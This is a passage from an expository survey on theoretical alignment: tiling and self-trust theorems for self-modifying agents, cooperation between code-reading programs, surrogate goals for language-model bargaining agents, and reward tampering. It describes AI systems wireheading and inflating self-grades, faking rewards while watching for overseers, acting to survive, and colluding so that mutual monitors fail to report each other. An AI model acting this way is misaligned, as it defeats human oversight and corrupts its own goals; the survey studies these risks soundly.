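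An agent that uses ordinary set theory does press the button. Because it can't trust its later self, it can't justify waiting, so it follows the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory avoids the paradox, and they warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Nearly the same procrastination is also possible in a system that reasons with probabilities, which Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get round Löb's theorem.

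### Successors that don't grow weaker

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless line of agents whose proof systems never fall below a fixed strength. One reverses the hierarchy, so that $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, which trusts $T_2$, and so on upwards. The plain version fails because $T_0$ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in $T_1$ by raising every index by one. It therefore ends up trusting itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. To prevent this translation, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff let $T_n$ trust $T_{n+1}$ only if the number $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A computer can check this condition for any particular $n$, so each agent can trust the next. But the translation requires a proof that the condition holds for all $n$, which arithmetic can't provide. Strangely, $T_0$ also proves that the condition fails for some $n$, and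 therefore that set theory is inconsistent.

The other construction adds an unknown whole number $\kappa$ to the agent's language. As long as $\kappa$ is above zero, the agent may accept what a successor proves in the same system, after replacing $\kappa$ with $\kappa - 1$. The system is consistent because $\kappa$ can be interpreted as any whole number. People outside the system can take $\kappa$ to be as large as they like, but it is unclear what $\kappa$ would mean to the agent. Both constructions show that the obstacle isn't absolute, though neither describes beliefs that anyone would want a real machine to have.

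Fallenstein and Soares report a more promising result. There is an infinite series of systems that prove only truths, in which each $T_n$ trusts $T_{n+1}$ about statements that a computer-checkable condition holds up to time $t$, for every $t$. An example of such a condition is "Up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world." Agents using these systems can justify an unlimited number of rewrites. "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have the required form, because no finite period of waiting could refute it. To handle expected utility, they have the agent discount the future, so that rewards far enough ahead make almost no difference. The agent can then compare its options over longer and longer finite periods.

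### Changing what counts as a reason to act

Weaver accepts Löb's theorem and changes the conditions under which the agent may act. He adds a new term, "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The agent may infer from $A$ that $A$ is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring $A$ from "$A$ is assertible". It also can't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. With these restrictions, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" produces no contradiction, and the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if the agent may take an action given $A$, it may also take that action given "$A$ is assertible". The agent can now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof.

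This leaves the designers, rather than the machine, to decide that assertibility is good enough to act on. Weaver proves that they are right if their starting axioms are true statements of arithmetic, because the system then never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. Consistent axioms aren't enough. For example, arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but the system extended from it proves that "0 = 1" is assertible.

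A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because the agent has to approve every judgment the successor might make. Weaver suggests that the simplest solution is to let the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean protecting some of its code from rewriting. If the successor must act, he introduces a series of unspecified numbers with $\kappa_i = \kappa_{i+1} + 1$. Agent $i$ acts only if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible to depth $\kappa_i$, where depth 2 means "it is assertible that it is assertible". Each agent can approve the next because the next one's standard appears slightly stricter. Ordinary whole numbers can satisfy any finite part of this series, but they can't decrease forever. Weaver concedes that the method is nonstandard, and thinks the problem as posed probably has no standard solution.

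Another possibility is to drop one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the proof still works if $\Box$ means "the agent believes". The agent must be able to consider self-referential sentences, believe every theorem, and believe what follows from its beliefs. Whenever it believes something, it must also believe that it believes it, which is called "positive introspection". The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief meet all these conditions once they allow self-reference, with absurd results. In one, the agent knows every statement, and in another it believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the requirement that an agent believe something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it.

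Dropping introspection blocks Löb's theorem but leaves a closely related paradox. Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the rules that whatever the agent knows is true and that it knows every theorem. Consider a sentence equivalent to "the agent doesn't know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, which proves the sentence, and since the agent knows every theorem, it does know it. This is the knower paradox, and it doesn't involve introspection. An agent that reasons freely about its own knowledge must therefore give up more than Ahrenbach proposes, although the argument doesn't affect belief, because a belief can be false. A proof-checking machine can't drop introspection anyway. A computer can verify mechanically that something is a proof in $T$, so whenever $T$ proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence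 is provable in $T$.

### Replacing proof with expected utility

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this in *Understanding Trust* to prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, though they describe the results as sketches. In their terms, an agent at one moment trusts itself at another if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the choice it makes at that other moment. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones with respect to every modification that could remove those properties.

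A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each observation, and anything the agent remembers counts as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifying: they force the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. Every self-modifying action $a_m$ has a double $\hat a_m$ that looks the same from outside but doesn't change the agent. If $a_m$ is a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron, $\hat a_m$ is the robot only pretending to. Replacing each self-modifying action with its double and writing the forced responses directly into the policy gives the "effective policy", which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends in a single answer, and that self-modifications never fail.

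Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. The standard illustration is "counterfactual mugging". Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$10. On tails, it gives the agent \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it will refuse, because paying can now only lose money. But a policy of paying is worth

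$$\tfrac12(-10) + \tfrac12(100) = 45$$

dollars on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that expects to update would therefore want to rewrite itself before the coin lands, so its way of choosing doesn't tile. An updateless agent pays without any rewriting.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time and picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior:

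$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a).$$

This can leave an agent badly coordinated with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and an experimenter erases its memory of the first press but tells it which attempt it is on. Two greens pay \$10, two reds pay \$5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent gives probability $r$ to red on the other attempt, red is worth $5r$ and green $10(1-r)$, so it presses red whenever $r$ is above two thirds. It can press red both times and earn half of what it could have had. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, avoids this by choosing the whole policy at once:

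$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}(u \mid \pi^* = \pi).$$

### What the three theorems assume

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, policy fairness, under which a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. This allows a world that penalises agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but rules out one that penalises them for being written in C++. Under policy fairness, every self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

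The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the fairness assumption. That assumption excludes the most ordinary reason for a machine to rewrite itself, which is to do the same things faster or with less energy. The theorem also permits ties, so an indifferent agent might still rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues also object that UDT 1.1 settles every choice in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose decisions it doesn't know, which leaves the Vingean requirement untested.

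UDT 1.0 makes each choice only when it arises, so its later selves have something to decide. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles by adding an assumption called policy coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. This excludes cases like the two buttons. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By fairness, its effective policy is just as good as its actual one. By coordination, the action that the effective policy recommends here must look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. The argument is valid, but the agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its decisions are good, and Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

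Their third theorem replaces this assumption with several narrower ones about how the agent reasons. A self-modification may now force only one later response, $\bar a$, which can't itself be a self-modification. Let $a$ stand for a present action that doesn't modify the agent and $a'$ for its later action. The proof is then a chain:

$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid a_m) = \mathbb{E}(u \mid \hat a_m, \bar a) \;\le\; \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}(u \mid a, a') \;\le\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}(u \mid a,\ \text{later action is the best one}) \;=\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}(u \mid a).$$

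The first equality is a more detailed form of fairness, in which forcing a later response is worth the same as pretending to force it when the agent would respond that way anyway. The next step holds because the best pair of actions is at least as good as any particular pair. The last equality means that the agent can rely on its later self to choose the best action without being forced. This requires the agent to be certain that it follows UDT 1.0 and that this rule will select the later half of the best pair, so the argument still depends on the coordination assumption. This certainty is also a demanding requirement for an embedded agent, because it rules out any chance of a hardware fault or of a person rewriting the machine.

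The remaining step depends on an assumption called faith in joint argmax. The agent need not know which later action is best, but it must value "whichever action is best" at least as highly as the best action it can name. Suppose a robot values a later trip by route A at 8 and by route B at 3, but expects only 6 from "whichever route I find best at the time". It then has a reason to force route A now. Ruling this out requires something like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. Demski and colleagues admit that this almost violates the Vingean requirement. The third theorem improves on the second because the agent has to reason about its own decision procedure to reach the conclusion. But a real machine is unlikely to estimate the results of its later choices so well, because its later self will think of things that it hasn't.

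### Agents that don't know everything they could work out

A more realistic theorem would cover agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. Demski and colleagues hope to start from logical induction, but logical induction fits poorly with updateless reasoning. An updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs, which it expresses as prices, are nearly arbitrary. They want an agent that acts on its later conclusions whenever doing so would lead to better results.

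A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates their idea. The coin is biased, and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice flips. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the best policy is to use them and pay only if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and pay. An updateless agent therefore learns from evidence in the ordinary way unless the situation rewards it for ignoring the evidence. Demski and colleagues would like it to learn from evidence that comes from thinking in the same way, but they don't yet have a satisfactory definition of such evidence.

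*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 note, deals with the estimates instead. It assumes that the agent may undervalue its later choice by some amount $\varepsilon$ and proves that a self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most $\varepsilon$, so the error passes through the chain without growing. It then uses the theory of bounded rational inductive agents, which learn by testing promises of reward, to prove that the error averages out to zero over many rounds.

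One extra condition is that the agent's present choice must not be evidence about its later one. In the note's example, one action earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and another earns 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better in both cases. But if taking the first action is a sign that the agent will choose worse later, and taking the second is a sign that it will choose better, then the agent expects 0.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second. The note offers two ways to do without this condition. One may produce a policy that is not the best overall, and the other requires the agent to explore.

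An error that averages out to zero may still occur infinitely often, as long as it becomes rare. This is tolerable when each mistake affects only one round. But a rewrite that permanently changes how the agent learns could prevent the later rounds in which it would have corrected its estimate. Demski and colleagues expect even the most realistic tiling theorems to keep some limits on self-modification for a similar reason, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change.

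Work on the "utility–learning tension" describes how such damage could happen even when the goal stays the same. As *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) summarises it, a change that raises an agent's expected performance can also destroy the statistical conditions for further learning. Learning guarantees that hold for any source of data survive only if every model the agent can turn itself into stays below a fixed limit of complexity. Beyond that limit, an agent might fit every correction people give it without learning anything useful that applies more generally.

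### Good and bad goals tile equally well

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that one broad class of self-modifying programs has no unchangeable part where a designer could place the goal to protect it. A finite series of permitted rewrites can turn the original program into any other program. The proof uses a trivial test for which rewrites to permit, so it doesn't show that a selective agent would make those changes. It does show that the goal's survival in such programs depends on which changes the agent accepts, which is the subject of the tiling theorems.

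Those theorems place no conditions on what the utility function $u$ measures. If $u$ rewards curing disease and $-u$ rewards spreading it, the same proofs apply to both, provided that the assumptions hold for each. An agent with the harmful goal would be just as willing to let its future self choose. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) reaches the same conclusion from a different model, in which agents that judge the future by their current utility function do not want to change it. It notes that this offers little reassurance if the function was bad to begin with.

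Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will eventually help people decide when to trust an AI system, with people as the earlier agent and the machine as the later one. In the present theorems, however, the two agents share a utility function and a prior because they are the same agent at different times. People and a machine they have built share neither unless someone has already given the machine the right goal. Until then, successful tiling makes a mistake in the goal harder to remove, because each version of the machine would have as little reason as the last to correct it.

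## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate?

An agent that can read its successor's code may also meet other agents whose code it can read, and they may be able to read its code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, agents built on reflective oracles defect, but programs that can read each other's code first can each make their move depend on what the other's code will do.

### Cooperation between exact copies

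*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs instead of moves. Each program can read the others as text before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player would do better by submitting a different program.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from the twin example, two players who both submit this program earn 3 each. A player who switches to a different program faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching, even though they play only once.

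A similar program works in any game. It plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the programs match, and otherwise helps punish the player whose program differs. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome in which each player does at least as well as they could if the others did their best to punish them. Mutual defection meets this condition too, so access to code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

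Cooperation between exact copies is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs will defect if one has an added comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of them all in advance.

### Proving that the other player will cooperate

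*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only truths, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable.

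When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them initially gave the right answer for a valid reason. In fact, the FairBots cooperate. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", let $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first", and let $\Box$ mean "PA proves". PA can prove each of these steps:

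1. $\Box A \rightarrow B$ and $\Box B \rightarrow A$, because that is how the programs work.
2. $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$, because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$, from steps 1 and 2.
4. $A \wedge B$, by Löb's theorem.

Both searches therefore succeed. Löb's theorem produces the better outcome here, although it stops one agent from approving its own copy and leads another to take five dollars instead of ten. The proof depends only on what the programs do, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common.

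FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so it formally plays the role of CooperateBot in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return.

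PrudentBot avoids this mistake by cooperating only under two conditions:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 5. FairBot meets both conditions. The second condition needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA can't do itself. PrudentBot can't be exploited, and it cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

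No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to reward or punish any feature of a program. Barasz and colleagues' TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot earns 3 and PrudentBot earns 1. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they found no satisfactory definition of "optimal" that excludes such opponents.

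### Programs with a limit on their proofs

A FairBot that searches through all possible proofs never stops if there is no proof to find. Critch therefore considers $\text{FairBot}_k$, which checks only proofs of up to $k$ characters. This requires a new version of Löb's theorem. Let $\Box_n$ mean "there is a proof of at most $n$ characters", and let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$. Critch proved that

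$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\; \big(\Box_{f(k)}\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big), \text{ then } \vdash \forall k > \hat k\;\; p(k) \text{ for some } \hat k,$$

where $\vdash$ means that the formal system proves what follows, and $f$ is a function that grows fast enough.

The proof follows the usual argument for Löb's theorem while keeping track of length. The general argument is written out only once, and the number of characters needed to apply it to a particular $k$ depends on the length of $k$ when written out, which is roughly $\log k$. The permitted length $f(k)$ grows faster than the length of these steps, so the whole argument fits for large enough $k$. Taking $p(k)$ to be "$\text{FairBot}_k$ cooperates with itself" shows that two FairBots with a high enough limit cooperate. Critch extended this to programs with different code and different limits, provided that each cooperates whenever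 it finds a proof that the other will.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory for a specific formal system and checks it by computer. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. The paper also solves an open problem about FairBot's mirror image, a program that defects if it can prove its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same one that makes two FairBots cooperate.

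When FairBot meets its mirror image, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image therefore always make opposite moves against each other. FairBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it is unexploitable.

PrudentBot fares less well when its proofs are limited in length. To confirm that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that FairBot's search fails, and it may not be able to do so within its own limit. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself if it can prove this, and defects against both if it can't. Duclaux and colleagues show that a short enough proof would settle an open question in logic, which is whether a system can prove in about $n$ characters that it has no contradiction of length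 $n$. So nobody yet knows whether the limited PrudentBot cooperates as the original does.

These results also give little information about running time. A limit of $k$ characters makes the search finite, but Duclaux and colleagues call the search computationally impractical, and they prove how the programs behave rather than running them.

### Running the other program instead

An agent could also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, but two agents that always run each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple program that avoids this problem. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it cooperates without running the opponent's code. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

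When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being the last. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the chain has 20 steps on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time and earns $0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.2$ on average, instead of the 3 it could earn by cooperating. The program is slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot, but it is far easier to run.

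Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs respond identically to opponents that behave identically, so adding a comment to an opponent's code makes no difference. They also compare the chain of simulations to a repeated game. Cooperating without simulating corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to responding to the previous round, so Oesterheld's program resembles tit-for-tat. With three players, however, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues warn that the number of simulations grows without end if $\varepsilon$ is small.

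### Language models as players

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test some of these ideas. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. This task is easier than predicting a program that is also trying to predict its reader.

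In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, two players each wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the programs then played ten rounds. Some players were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The game was either the prisoner's dilemma or one of collecting coins on a grid, where taking the other player's coins hurts that player.

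Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the initial mix.

However, the programs analysed their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied on the history of play, much as tit-for-tat does. Repeated play alone, without access to code, can explain this cooperation, so the experiment is weak evidence that language models would cooperate in a single round as FairBots do.

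It also gave the players full access to each other's programs, whereas AI systems usually have much less information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues simulated the more limited case with eight programs that receive only probabilities for which program they are facing. They measured transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity these probabilities remove. In one test, programs cooperated only if the probability of facing an opponent they would want to cooperate with was at least 80%. When 47% of the uncertainty was removed, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The sharp threshold depends on the choice of programs and on assuming a negative answer to the question about short proofs.

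Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, and neither player randomises over programs, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. Testing a program's behaviour therefore can't sustain cooperation if the program can recognise a test and act differently the rest of the time.

### The same payoffs, different behaviour

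Two players with identical payoffs cooperate if both submit FairBot, and defect if both submit its mirror image, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. A utility function therefore doesn't determine how an agent will behave among other agents. FairBot doesn't contain a utility function, since the payoffs belong to whoever submits it.

This gives some agents a reason to rewrite themselves, as counterfactual mugging does. An agent that always defects will earn 1 against a FairBot that reads its code, but it would earn 3 if it first turned itself into a FairBot, while keeping the same goal.

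Cooperation between machines is not always good for people. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that two such systems might each achieve their own goals better if neither reported the other. Their cooperation would then be collusion against the people who rely on the checks. In the simulations, the transparency that allows cooperation also allows this collusion. It therefore matters whether a machine's code is open to its overseers or to the other machines.

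PrudentBot would exploit a person who trusts a machine whatever it does, because that person is in CooperateBot's position. Barasz and colleagues observe that if we cared about viruses nearly as much as about our friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, a machine that cared enough about people would not be in a prisoner's dilemma with them. A good decision procedure can help agents with different goals cooperate, but only a goal that gives weight to people's interests protects those who cannot retaliate.

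### Goals that deflect threats

Even a goal that matches what people value can expose them to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend \$100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market, and if it refuses, Alice may carry out the threat.

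A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent to redirect such threats. He makes the agent care as much about Alice burning \$100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success.

For example, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob \$1,000, the advertising would cost him \$3,000, and the agent gives in to 60% of threats. If Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, Bob's expected loss is

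$$0.6 \times 1000 + 0.4 \times 3000 = 1800$$

dollars under the original threat. If she threatens to burn money, it is only \$600. Alice is no worse off, because she still succeeds 60% of the time and spends \$100 the rest of the time.

This works only under several conditions:

- The substitute threat must be harmless to Bob and cost Alice as much to carry out as the original.
- The agent must give in to both threats equally often. If it gave in less often to the substitute, Alice would go back to advertising. If it gave in more often, she would have more to gain from threatening Bob.
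- Alice must believe that the agent really responds this way.
- The agent must not pursue the surrogate goal in other situations, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

Even then, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since both work equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat, but if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal, she would carry out the harmful threat more often.

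Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines these as changes to the players' programs that leave every player at least as well off, whatever programs they started with. The players don't need to agree on how the original game would have gone. In one version, called renegotiation, each program first computes what the original programs would do. If the result is wasteful, such as a fight over a prize they could have shared, and both programs support renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players. However, the guarantee compares the new programs with a fixed set of originals. If players make more aggressive demands because conflict is less harmful, they could still end up worse off.

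Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic that are now several generations old. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. They wanted the models to give in to the first two equally often. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on suitable responses worked much better, as did using three separate prompts to have the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.

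The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the probabilities of the model's choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the trained models. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test whether real opponents would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. They note that many threats have no obvious substitute. For example, Bob's agent might be able to answer negative advertising with a positive campaign, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

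The three-prompt method hides the substitute threat from the model when it decides whether to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a model that recognizes the threat as a substitute may be less willing to give in, because carrying it out won't hurt the user. The same problem would affect any machine that tries to work out what its user wants. It would infer that Bob doesn't mind Alice burning her own money and refuse to give in, so Alice would go back to threatening his business. To protect Bob, the machine has to act as though it minds Alice burning her money, even though he doesn't.

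## Can a goal be protected from the agent that pursues it?

AIXI's reward is part of its input, and an agent inside its world may be able to tamper with the sensor, wire, or program that produces that reward. The tiling theorems don't protect against this, because a successor that also seeks a high reward signal would have the same reason to tamper.

A short proof in Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) quantifies an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, tampering always produces an observed reward of 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. If the agent discounts each later turn by a factor $\gamma$, constant tampering earns the highest possible total, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. One turn of honest work, followed by the best possible behaviour, earns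 at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, so tampering is better for the agent at every discount rate. If honest work earns 0.8, choosing it for one turn lowers the agent's total from that turn onward by at least 0.2. The proof assumes that tampering is free, always available and never punished.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) generalized this shortcut as a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before receiving them. On each turn, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d_t$. The world produces an observation $o^e_t$, but the agent receives $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. Ring and Orseau considered four AIXI-based agents with different goals and gave informal arguments about whether each would use the box.

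The reinforcement learner wants reward, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per turn. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if honest behaviour would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

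$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If it expects 0.5 from honest behaviour, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal seeker gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each turn of delay halves that utility. Suppose that actually reaching the goal takes ten turns, but the box could fake success with three observations. The agent then does better using the box if the probability that it works is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction seeker gets utility from predicting its observations correctly, so it makes the box show something perfectly predictable.

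Only the knowledge seeker mostly leaves the box alone. Its goal is to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, and observations it wrote itself rule out very few. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it avoids the box only because its goal is to gain information, and that goal doesn't take people's welfare into account. It might learn a great deal from experiments that harm them.

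Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the reinforcement learner's code is a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and earns no reward. The learner can give itself full reward for as long as its own code survives, so it behaves optimally by acting like an agent whose only goal is survival. It can fake the reward and leave the rest of its observations accurate, which lets it watch for threats, including an overseer who might repair the reward channel. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so using the box keeps them from seeing threats.

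Africa and Ting also tested a simple shortcut of this kind. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95, while an external measure of quality stayed near 0.05. Grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92. When the external measure set the reward instead, the gap was still about 0.55, so the incentive explains only part of the inflation. The experiment shows that training can reinforce inflated grades, but it doesn't show whether trained systems come to seek reward as a goal.

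### Judging the future by the present goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a different way to connect an agent to its goal. Suppose designers have a program that scores any record of actions and observations. They could put the program in a box that sends its output to the agent as reward. The agent would then predict the box's output and look for ways to raise it, including replacing the box. Dewey's "observation-utility maximiser" instead uses the program as its own utility function $U$, and chooses

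$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<t}\,a)\; U(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over complete histories. When this agent considers replacing the program, it predicts the history that would follow and scores that history with the program it has now.

For example, suppose the program counts deliveries. Over the next ten turns, the agent can either make six deliveries or make none and rewrite the program to report ten. An agent that maximises the reported number compares 6 with 10 and rewrites the program. Dewey's agent compares 6 with 0 and makes the deliveries.

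This protects the scoring program but not the information it receives. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker applies a fixed utility function to its observations, yet it uses the delusion box because fake observations satisfy that function. A history also includes the agent's actions, so $U$ could give a low score to any history in which the agent faked its observations. But the designers would have to write a function that recognises every way of faking them.

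Dewey's agent can also be uncertain about its goal. It then replaces $U(h)$ with an average over possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities given the history:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<t}\,a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\; U(h).$$

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. In this design, updating the probabilities is an abstract step in the calculation, so the agent can't physically rewire it.

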